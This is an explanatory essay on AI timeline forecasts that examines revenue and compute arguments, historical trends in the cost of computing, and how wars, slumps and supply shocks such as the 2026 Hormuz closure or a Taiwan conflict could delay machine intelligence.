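Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, also expects growth to slow, but he looks mainly at revenue. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do every job that people can do remotely, and a chance of around 30% that this happens within ten years. His milestone is close to machine intelligence, since most intellectual work can be done remotely.

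Erdil estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for remote work, and he treats AI revenue of that size as a sign that AI has automated that work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But from early 2023 to early 2025, its annualized revenue grew roughly linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries.

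Erdil considers the linear trend too pessimistic and prefers something in between, with the growth rate falling about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the next doubling took a year, seven doublings would take 26 years on this path, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate. As a precedent, he cites the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation.

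The revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI show little sign of such a slowdown yet. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* simply extrapolates the leading AI companies' revenue from about $20 billion in 2025. At 4.1-fold growth a year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Growth that fast must eventually slow, but Erdil's median requires it to slow well before AI can do most remote work.

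Erdil also argues that automating remote work will take at least as much computing as the brains of the people who do it now. He expects AI to lose much of its speed and cost advantage as it takes on harder work. Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimates their advantage at about a thousand times in translation and less than ten times in agentic research. He calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 FLOP/s. That is about ten times the computing power of all human brains, using Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

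Computing equal to that of eight billion human brains could exist before the 2040s. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could together do about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Eight billion brains would amount to 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is 400 times as much. If the chips' total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will match the brains in about mid-2032. If growth falls to 1.4-fold a year after 2028, it will match them in about 2038. Erdil's compute argument therefore supports a date in the 2040s only if growth slows early or AI needs considerably more computing than the brain.

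His other reason for a late date is that he doubts AI research can speed up much without more compute and data. He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He expects much faster growth once AI has automated a large part of the economy, because it could then help to build chips and power plants. But that help would come too late to bring the automation much closer.

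### Why the yearly chance could fall after 2030

Slower growth also changes how likely machine intelligence is to arrive in each year. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He once thought it odd to give this decade a large share of the probability, since nobody knows what AGI requires. He changed his mind because the uncertainty is about how much effective compute AGI needs, and effective compute is growing much faster this decade than it did before or probably will afterwards.

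Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute will grow by about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the four years after GPT-4 and by more than ten orders of magnitude over the decade. Moore's law at its fastest delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade. Much of the present growth comes from gains that companies can make only once. A budget can rise from a million dollars to hundreds of billions, but afterwards it can grow little faster than the economy. Like Brian, he expects the gains from specialised chips to run out. Algorithms can keep improving, but more slowly once most of the talented people who could work on them are already doing so.

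A simple calculation shows how slower growth in computing changes a forecast. Suppose that machine intelligence needs at most 20 orders of magnitude more effective compute than existed at the start of 2027, and that each of those 20 has a 5% chance of being the one that suffices. Suppose also that effective compute grows 16-fold a year (1.2 orders of magnitude) until the end of 2031, then either continues at that pace or only doubles each year (0.3 orders of magnitude).

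| Chance that machine intelligence has arrived | Fast growth continues | Growth slows after 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2028 |
| 30% | Start of 2032 | Start of 2032 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2042 | 2072 |

The slowdown does not change the early dates, but it delays the median by ten years and the 90% date by 30. If machine intelligence has not arrived by the start of 2031, the chance that it arrives that year is about 8%. The equivalent chance for 2032 is about 2%. The years before the slowdown are the most likely individual years, even though there is a 70% chance that machine intelligence arrives after them. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks the single most likely year should fall in this decade, though he accepts that people can disagree about the median.

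The example's numbers are arbitrary, and its assumption of equal chances matters most. A forecaster who believes machine intelligence needs only five more orders of magnitude of compute would expect it before the slowdown, while one who is sure it needs 12 would expect it around 2052 and give almost no chance to this decade. Fast growth makes this decade especially likely only for forecasters who think the requirement could fall anywhere in a wide range that includes the amounts of compute this decade will reach.

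The argument also assumes that machine intelligence is limited by compute. If it depends instead on an insight that a researcher could have in any year, whatever computers are available, the yearly chance of achieving it need not fall when compute grows more slowly. But the present boom funds researchers as well as chips, so even discoveries that need little compute may become less frequent after it ends.

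The slowdown also depends on progress in AI. Aschenbrenner thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. If AI came close to that, investors would have a strong reason to keep raising budgets, and AI could help improve algorithms and chips. A slowdown around 2030 is therefore most likely if AI has turned out less useful than its developers hoped. More progress would also remain to be made in that case, which further lengthens the tail of late arrival dates.

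Published forecasts are lopsided in the same way. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 10% date is five years before his median, while his 90% date is more than 50 years after it. His model's 90% date was 2062, but he chose a later one mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Kokotajlo, whose median for automated coding was 2030, still gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

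## What have past wars, slumps and disasters done to progress in computing?

A war or a depression could slow the growth of computing even while companies still wanted more chips. Kurzweil thought such events had barely affected it in the past. In *Singularity is Near Appendix*, he estimates that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he was writing. In STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a talk published by an entrepreneurship centre at Stanford, the speaker sees "absolutely no coupling to the economy" and mentions the Great Depression, the recessions and the First World War.

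Kurzweil's appendix explains the growth with two equations:

computing speed = c₁ × knowledge

yearly growth of knowledge = c₂ × computing speed

The model makes computing grow exponentially. It leaves out money, factories and customers, so slumps have no effect in it. But if a war destroyed half of the relevant knowledge, computing speed would halve and then grow at its old rate, staying permanently one doubling behind where it would have been.

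### A break around 1944

The economist William Nordhaus gathered data on 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found that a dollar bought about 7 trillion times as much calculation in 2006 as it did when people worked by hand in 1850. Nearly all of the gain came after 1945:

| Period | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
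|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The rate of progress before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparing typical machines from each period instead gives about 3% a year, which is still very slow. The break in the trend most likely came in 1944, but the data don't rule out the years on either side.

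This contradicts Kurzweil's account of the early decades. If computing had doubled every three years from 1900 to 1939, it would have improved about 8,000-fold. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold improvement from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Estimates of early machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three, far too little to explain the gap.

These data can't show whether the First World War or the Depression slowed computing, because Nordhaus had reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940, too few to reveal a pause of several years. There was also little progress in that period to interrupt. Demand for calculators remained strong despite the First World War. Manufacturers made about 780,000 between 1911 and 1920, compared with 120,000 in the previous ten years.

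The Second World War appears to have sped up computing. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Koomey, Berard and colleagues, in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, call 14 February 1946 a pivotal day in human history because the War Department announced ENIAC that day.

Wartime factories also supplied computer parts. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the weak points of the chip industry, describes how engineers in Princeton built an influential early computer from a vacuum tube called the 6J6. These tubes were cheap because manufacturers had made so many during the war. They were also more reliable than expensive tubes sold as long-lasting, because the types made in the largest numbers had the fewest faults. Willis Ware, one of the engineers, said he did not know what they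 would have used without the 6J6.

It is harder to say how much later electronic computers would have come in peacetime. Nordhaus dates the first computers built from relays (electrically operated switches) to 1939, so the move away from purely mechanical calculation had begun before most of the military money arrived. The war also caused setbacks, such as the 1943 air raid on Berlin that destroyed the Z3, a programmable relay computer built by the engineer Konrad Zuse. Computing advanced fastest in the United States, where laboratories were safe from bombing and the government spent heavily on calculation.

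### Does lost time come back?

Suppose the cost of computing halves every two years, and a war stops progress for three years. When the war ends, computing costs 2.8 times as much as people had expected. If progress then continues at its old rate, every later milestone arrives three years late. If engineers instead catch up with the old trend, only the milestones due before they catch up arrive late.

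Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare two equations that correspond to these outcomes. In both, y is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, and μ is the usual yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The first describes a trend that returns to its old path:

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

The shock e_t affects only year t so, taken literally, the fourth year after a three-year halt began would bring four years' worth of progress. A gradual catch-up is more realistic. For example, laboratories might keep working while factories were closed, and manufacturers could then adopt several improvements in quick succession.

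The second equation describes a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so the shocks add up:

y_t = y_0 + μt + (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t)

A bad year raises all later costs by the same percentage. This would happen if engineers had to finish each improvement before starting the next, and so could not skip the work they had missed.

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For each past year, they estimated the usual rate of change from the previous five yearly changes and used it to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. They made 6,391 such forecasts. If shocks accumulate, the average squared error should grow in proportion to

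τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the second from misjudging the usual rate of change.

The errors grew with time much as this formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match them by supposing that a bad year also makes the next one worse:

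y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θ × v_(t−1)

The best fit had θ, the share of a shock that carries over into the next year's change in costs, at 0.63. At that value, a shock that adds 10% to costs this year adds about 6% more next year, and costs then stay about 17% above their old path. The value is uncertain, since estimating θ separately for each technology gives an average of only about 0.25. Averaging costs over each year can also make a shock seem to carry over when it does not.

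The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year in the data, and a typical yearly shock was equivalent to about half a year of progress. Over ten years, even without a war, such shocks and the uncertainty about the trend would typically make a forecast 1.7 years too early or too late, or 2.3 years if θ is 0.63.

The evidence favours lasting shocks, but not conclusively. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods. But most of the series cover only 15 to 20 years, which is too short for the usual statistical test of whether shocks are permanent. Most of the shocks were also small, such as a year of expensive raw materials, and their effects may last for more or less time than those of a large shock, such as the bombing of a factory.

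Nordhaus's figures contain one long slow period. If computing per dollar had kept growing as it did from 1945 to 1955, it would have reached its actual 1985 level 7.7 years earlier. By 1995 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 years, and by 2005 computing was about two years ahead of the old trend. Growth appears to have returned to the trend, though a random walk can also drift back by chance, and a different starting decade would give different gaps. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. One of his two methods shows it beginning in the 1960s, before the oil crisis of 1973, so the slump that followed the crisis is unlikely to have caused it.

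### Time or experience?

Whether a slump slows progress depends partly on what makes a technology cheaper. Researchers who compare many technologies use "Moore's law" more broadly than people in the chip industry do, for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−rt)

Here B is a constant and r is the yearly rate of decline. The cost depends only on time, so a fall in demand does not affect it.

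In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units ever made:

cost = B × x^(−w)

The exponent w measures how strongly costs respond to experience. Manufacturers learn by producing, so they learn more slowly when they sell less. Under a third rule, Goddard's law, cost depends on each year's output, because large factories produce each unit more cheaply than small ones.

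Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips, 50 million of them last year, and expects to make another 100 million this year. In a slump, it makes only 25 million:

| Rule | What cost depends on | Effect of the slump that year |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, in the broad sense | Time | Cost falls as usual |
| Wright's law | All units ever made | Cost falls about a third as much as usual |
| Goddard's law | Units made that year | Cost rises |

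Under Wright's law, the lasting damage depends on how demand recovers. If sales return to their old path and buyers take 200 million chips the following year, the industry will have made 325 million chips in total instead of 400 million. Costs are then less than four months behind, and the gap almost disappears within a few years. If sales instead resume doubling from the lower level of 25 million, costs end up two years behind and stay there.

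*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. It fitted every rule to the earlier years and predicted the later ones. Wright's law predicted best, with the broad version of Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was clearly worse over short periods.

The two leading rules performed alike because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially. If total production grows at a constant rate g, then under Wright's law costs also fall at a constant rate, w × g. The rules then give the same forecast, so we can't tell from periods of steady growth which is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found the same problem in a later test, where if one rule's forecast was badly wrong, the other's usually was too, in the same direction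 and by a similar amount.

A large fall in production would separate the effect of production on costs from the effect of time, but Nagy and colleagues had few examples. Peacetime data are also hard to interpret because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so rising production may be a result of falling costs as well as a cause.

François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer therefore turned to American military production in the Second World War. The government ordered aircraft and ships for the war, largely regardless of whether their prices had fallen. Production also rose and then declined, so experience and time did not move together as closely as usual. According to the summary in INET Oxford's *INET Researcher Seminar*, roughly half of the fall in costs came from growing experience and the other half from a trend that depended only on time.

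If chips followed the same pattern, their costs would fall about two-thirds as much as usual in the example's slump year. The comparison is loose because wartime factories were often making new products at great speed, so their workers had more to learn than usual. The part of the fall in costs that depended on time may also include the effects of wartime research that would not be funded in a depression.

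### A recession, a flood and a shortage

Prices can deviate from a trend for years without any change in what engineers can do. Nagy and colleagues mention that solar power had become more expensive by 2009, partly because of the cost of materials, and that industry experts expected the rise to be brief. The effect of the materials shortage was temporary. By 2013 a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt, and prices had fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980 despite the interruption.

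The recession that began in 2008 reduced chip sales much more than it slowed improvements in chips. Worldwide chip sales fell by about 9% in 2009, then rose by about 32% in 2010. Intel, then the leading chip maker, introduced new manufacturing generations in late 2007, early 2010 and spring 2012, a little over two years apart. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, asked whether slower progress in computing might explain why productivity had grown slowly in many countries since the mid-2000s. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed.

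Research cuts during the recession could have taken that long to have an effect, but the growing difficulty of shrinking transistors is a more likely cause. Wright's law also implies that one weak year followed by a strong recovery should do little lasting harm. But these figures measure the cost of computing, not how a recession affects spending on AI, which has accounted for most of the growth in training compute.

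Supply can fail much more suddenly than demand. In December 2010, a 0.07-second power interruption ruined chips at a Toshiba memory plant in Japan. Toshiba expected to ship 20% less flash memory for two months, enough to reduce world shipments by about 7.5%. But it still had its equipment and engineers, so it could still develop better chips.

Thailand made roughly 40% of the world's hard disks when floods hit the country in 2011, and shipments fell by nearly a third in the last quarter of that year. Some disks doubled in price within weeks. Most production recovered in 2012, but the price of a gigabyte took about two years to return to its pre-flood level.

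Even after that recovery, disks were well behind their old trend. In Farmer and Lafond's data, disk costs had fallen by about 44% a year, so two years of normal progress would have cut them by 69%. A gigabyte therefore cost about three times what the trend implied. The floods caused the jump in price, but they probably don't explain why later progress was slower. Engineers were already finding it hard to pack more data onto each disk, and mergers had left only three large manufacturers, with less reason to compete on price.

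Chips were scarce from 2020 to 2022, mainly because demand had outgrown supply. Carmakers cancelled orders early in the pandemic, then found that computer and phone makers had taken up the factory capacity. At the peak of the shortage, some graphics cards sold for two or three times their list price. Yet worldwide chip sales rose by about 26% in 2021. Factories were making more chips than ever, so under Wright's law the industry should have kept learning at least as fast as before.

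AI developers kept increasing their training compute through the chip shortage. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, took about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. A few developers could outbid other customers, and they needed only a small share of the world's chips. Some of them may have trained their models later than they wanted, or made them smaller, but any delay was too short to be noticeable when training compute was growing about fivefold a year.

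*Slowing Moore's Law* points out that the chip industry developed in an unusually peaceful period. Since the 1950s, no major war has reached the main chip-making countries, such as the United States, Japan and Taiwan, and governments have heavily subsidised chip research. The industry has also become more concentrated. About 20 companies could make 130-nanometre chips, which were advanced in the early 2000s, but only five could make 22- and 20-nanometre chips a decade later. With so few factories making the best chips, manufacturers elsewhere are less able to replace production lost to a war or an earthquake.

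## Would an unrelated shock change the date now?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, almost stopped. Until then, about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a third of its helium had passed through the strait. The war's causes lie outside AI, and it began while companies were spending more on computing than ever, so it gives some idea of how well AI can withstand an unrelated shock.

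Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea depend on power stations that burn imported gas, and their factories use helium to cool silicon wafers. According to Tom's Hardware's March article *The ongoing Strait of Hormuz blockage*, shortages of helium, aluminium and gas could badly affect chipmaking and data centres.

### Why Epoch AI expected little harm

Six weeks into the war, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) argued that the growth of computing would probably continue even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas, and TSMC alone uses about 8% of the island's electricity. In 2024 this came to 25 billion kilowatt-hours, at an average industrial price of about 11 cents:

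25 billion kWh × $0.11 per kWh ≈ $3 billion

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC spends under 3% of its revenue on electricity. More than half of its revenue is operating profit, and Nvidia earns even larger margins when it sells the finished chips. Electricity would have to become well over ten times as expensive to threaten production, whereas gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. Taiwan might have to ration power, but its government would probably cut off other industries before chip factories.

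The argument about helium was similar. By one estimate, chipmakers use about 24% of the world's helium. Two-thirds of the supply came from outside the Gulf, nearly three times what chipmakers use, so they could get enough by outbidding other users. Epoch AI was less confident about this because the article's author knew less about helium than about the economics of computing.

Most AI data centres are in the United States, where gas prices hardly changed. American terminals were already exporting as much LNG as they could, so foreign buyers could not bid up the domestic price. Existing data centres elsewhere were also fairly safe, because electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while renting out the chip brings in over $15,000. But a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could lead companies to cancel some planned sites in Europe and Asia.

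Epoch AI considered investment from the Gulf states the most exposed. These states had reportedly put a total of $300 billion from oil and gas exports into AI, but the yearly flow was in the tens of billions, while AI capital spending worldwide was approaching $1 trillion a year. If the Gulf had supplied $50 billion of that trillion and then stopped, spending would have fallen by 5%. The largest technology companies' capital spending was growing 70% a year, and at that rate the industry would make up the loss in about five weeks.

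### Nine months later

The closure continued long after the two-week ceasefire in April. A second truce followed in June, but American strikes resumed on 8 July, according to Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất* (2026). EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reports that ships visible to tracking systems were crossing the strait at 6% of the pre-war rate in early December. Actual traffic was higher because many tankers cross with their transponders off. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports about 32 American-assisted crossings a day in late November, compared with 138 ships a day in 2025.

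Gas exports recovered more slowly than oil exports. From the start of the war to the end of August, Qatar exported 18 cargoes of LNG, compared with 509 in the same months of 2025, according to MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026). By November it was shipping about 1.4 cargoes a day, roughly half its usual rate.

The price shock also grew. In April, Epoch AI had cited an estimate that a year-long closure could push European gas to $40 per million British thermal units, almost four times the pre-war price. UA.News' *QatarEnergy extends force majeure on LNG supplies until the end of 2026* (2026) gives a 28 October price equivalent to about $32, or three times the pre-war price. Even if Taiwan's electricity price had also tripled, TSMC's electricity bill would have been less than a tenth of its 2024 revenue.

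Taiwan was more exposed to the loss of helium than Epoch AI's article suggested. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. But Taiwan switched suppliers quickly, and chipmakers also drew on their stocks. UDN's *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單* reports that the American share of Taiwan's purchases of helium and similar gases rose from under 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026.

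Helium's spot price tripled, but that doesn't seem to have closed any chip factories. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026), the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had not heard of any companies shutting their plants. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor reported that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

Poorer buyers were less able to pay. By the end of July, Pakistan and Bangladesh had spent about $1.9 billion to replace cancelled Qatari gas, more than twice what the cancelled gas would have cost, according to Semafor's *LNG shipments start moving through Hormuz in long road to recovery* (2026).

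The new helium supply is also vulnerable, because most American helium comes from a single site in Wyoming, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Qatar expects to need at least three years to return its damaged gas complex to full operation. An accident in Wyoming during that time would be much harder to absorb than the loss of Qatar's helium alone.

The effect on Gulf investment is less clear. Semafor's *Qatar eyes return of gas exports* reports that the International Monetary Fund expected Qatar's economy to shrink by 8.6% in 2026. That leaves less new money to invest, though Gulf funds could sell other assets to fund AI.

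Spending on AI rose sharply during the war. Analysts' forecasts of 2026 AI capital spending increased by half between January and July, and the computing capacity of the largest data centre stayed slightly ahead of its trend of doubling every seven months.

These trends rule out a large effect but not a small one. If the war had delayed the industry by a year, the world's AI computing power would be only 40% of what it would otherwise have been, assuming its usual 2.5-fold yearly growth, and that gap would be hard to miss. A one-month delay would leave computing power about 7% lower, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Demand for AI also grew very fast in 2026, which may have hidden some of the damage.

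Any harm would take even longer to show up in measures of AI's capabilities. Companies trained many of the models they released in 2026 on chips they had bought before the war. Even if chip production had fallen in the spring, scores on a capability index could have kept rising for months.

### A war over Taiwan

Chipmakers kept working through the Iran war because they could outbid other buyers for what they needed. A war over Taiwan could stop chip production itself. TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2025 its Arizona factory began producing some chips of the kind Nvidia uses. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) point out in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that these chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. They thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's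 chip industry before 2030.

Fighting could stop production by destroying the factories, or Taiwan could disable them to keep China from using them. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason consider sabotage of key machines more credible than demolition, which would do immense damage to Taiwan's economy.

Factories that survived an invasion might still have to close. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said an invasion would make the plants inoperable because they need constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. A blockade could have a similar effect without fighting on the island. Taiwan replaced Qatari helium with American helium in 2026 because ships could still reach its ports.

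Estimates of how long the disruption would last differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, cites a report that estimates other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a prediction that world microprocessor output would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

Twenty months looks too short, because rivals would have to learn to make equally good chips and also make enough of them, and a new advanced factory takes four to five years to plan and build. The estimate also assumes that the rivals keep operating, but an analyst cited by Tom's Hardware thinks a war over Taiwan would disrupt South Korean chipmakers too. By his figures, South Korea has 28% of the world's chipmaking capacity and Taiwan has 22%.

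The 15-year prediction assumes that the world loses Taiwan's factories, suppliers and engineers together. Replacing the factories would cost trillions of dollars, and equipment makers would need years to supply the chipmaking machines. Engineers elsewhere would have to work out how TSMC gets so many working chips from each wafer. Samsung and Intel also depend on materials from Taiwan. But the prediction comes from a discussion among people who follow the industry rather than from a model, and it may underestimate how fast governments and companies would act in an emergency.

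Critics of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted in 2023 that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC, and Intel about two. Samsung had recently made some of Nvidia's chips. Each generation now brings only a modest improvement, so the main problem with falling back one would be making enough chips. In 2024, AI chips needed only about 5% of the wafers from one of TSMC's advanced generations. If AI companies could outbid phone makers for capacity at the remaining factories, they might recover much sooner than other customers.

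This advantage shrinks as AI grows, because once AI chips fill most of the advanced factories in every country, AI companies will have few other customers left to outbid. Moving a chip to another manufacturer is also slow, because engineers have to adapt the design, make new masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and find out why early chips fail. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the loss of TSMC to cause a delay of a few years, which seems more plausible than 20 months or 15 years.

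### From lost chips to lost time

A gap in chip production need not delay machine intelligence by the same amount. Suppose no new AI chips appear for 20 months, during which the world's AI computing power would normally have grown 4.6-fold. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows threefold a year instead of 7.5-fold. Developers then make about 11 months' worth of normal progress in 20 months, so machine intelligence comes about nine months late. If algorithms can't improve without growing compute, the delay is closer to the full 20 months.

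By the same calculation, a three-year gap would delay the date by 16 months to three years. A 15-year collapse would be much worse, because most of the installed chips would wear out and the total would shrink.

A war in Taiwan would leave most of the chips already in data centres unharmed, since most AI data centres are in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic could also gain compute without any new chips. They used at most about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so control of all of it would give them at least five times as much. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's total takes 21 months to grow that much. But they would have to outbid every other user, or a government would have to force the other owners to give up their chips.

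Older factories could help too. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading model on older chips would cost up to 10 to 20 times as much as on the newest ones. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so a 10- to 20-fold loss would undo 1.4 to 1.9 years of growth. Governments might pay the extra cost, but older factories would need time to make that many chips.

If chips became scarce, researchers would still have their existing algorithms and might work harder on efficiency. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading competitors with its R1 model despite using far fewer chips, but had to delay its next model because it lacked compute.

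War could also bring AI more money. The US Army paid for ENIAC during the Second World War, and a government that came to see AI as decisive might pay for a similar programme. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says this is possible, but that the two sides might then attack each other's data centres and chip factories, which could delay AI considerably. In 2026, Iran struck Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI.

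Military money would be less useful without chips to buy. Wartime demand for vacuum tubes made computer parts cheap in the 1940s, but a war over Taiwan would put the main supplier of chips in the war zone, and armies would compete with AI companies for the remaining supply. A government programme could still pay for better algorithms and for new factories, which would help more in a long war than in a short one.

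### Would it be unrelated to AI?

AI might be one cause of a war over Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most, since China's leaders have long regarded the island's status as unresolved. But American export controls have cut China off from TSMC's best chips, so China would now lose less if the factories stopped. If its leaders thought the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they would have a reason to attack before the factories in Arizona could replace those in Taiwan.

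*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan could well begin before either government takes AGI seriously. China's military preparations don't depend on how capable AI is. The country has been building landing barges and practising with civilian ferries, and its armed forces reportedly aim to be ready for a conflict by 2027.

History may be a fair guide to the risk of a war over sovereignty, but it could lead us to greatly underestimate the risk of a war to stop a rival's AI programme in the last years before machine intelligence arrives.

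### The odds of derailment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are among the few forecasters who have quantified the risk from such shocks. They estimated the chance that each kind of shock would delay AGI past 2042 if the world were otherwise on course to have it by then. Under their definition, AGI must also cost no more than human workers.

| Shock | Basis of the estimate | Chance that it doesn't push AGI past 2042 |
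|---|---|---|
| Severe war | 40% chance of war × 75% chance that it causes enough delay | 70% |
| Natural pandemic | 18% chance over 20 years of one like the 1918 flu, which AGI might survive without much delay | 95% |
| Engineered pandemic | Expert forecasts that imply a 2% to 6% chance | 95% |
| Depression | 10% chance over 20 years × 50% chance that it causes enough delay | 95% |

Multiplying the last column gives about 60%, so there is a 40% chance that at least one shock causes AGI to miss the deadline. War accounts for most of that risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a war over Taiwan at perhaps 30% and of a global war at perhaps 10%. They say they then raised their estimate substantially because progress in AI would make war more likely. But 30% and 10% already add up to 40%, so the increase can be large only if the two risks overlap a great deal.

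The estimate for depressions is based on the Great Depression, the only slump in about 200 years that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought might have slowed technology. American patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s, yet inventors still produced a great deal in the 1930s. The 50% chance that another depression would delay AGI past the deadline is an assumption.

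These shocks explain little of why the essay's overall forecast is only 0.4%. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had ruled out all wars, pandemics and depressions, their forecast would have been about 0.7%. The low figure comes mainly from their doubts about algorithms, costs and the supply of chips.

One critic objected to multiplying the probabilities for events that tend to cause one another. For example, the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were connected. If pandemics and depressions delayed AGI only in worlds where a war had already delayed it, the chance of avoiding all the delays would be 70% instead of 60%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and depressions of the past century looked fairly independent, and that they had estimated each risk on the assumption that the others did not occur. Multiplying is correct for estimates made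 that way, though it is hard to be sure that anyone's intuitive estimates follow such a rule.

The same critic thought a severe war might intensify the race to build AI rather than disrupt it. The 75% figure allows for some wars that cause little delay, but it doesn't include a separate estimate of how much military spending might speed up AI.

The 75% also depends on when AGI would otherwise have arrived. A war in 2036 that caused a four-year delay would push AGI from 2040 to 2044, past the deadline. If AGI would otherwise have come in 2037, most of the necessary chips might already be in use, and the war might make little difference. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if AGI came by the deadline, it would most likely come in the last five years. They advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce their estimates of derailment substantially.

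### Near and distant dates

The further away machine intelligence is, the more time there is for a shock to come first. If the yearly chance p stays the same, the chance of at least one shock within T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

At an assumed 4% a year, this is about 12% over three years and 46% over 15.

| Years until machine intelligence would otherwise arrive | 2% a year | 4% a year | 8% a year |
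|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 12% | 22% |
| 5 | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 10 | 18% | 34% | 57% |
| 15 | 26% | 46% | 71% |

The right yearly figure is uncertain. In 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years, or 3% a year. Those five years have now passed without one, as the forecasters thought likely. When *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* appeared, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37%, or around 10% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance of derailment over 20 years, which implies about 2.5% a year, but that counts only shocks that delay AGI past their deadline.

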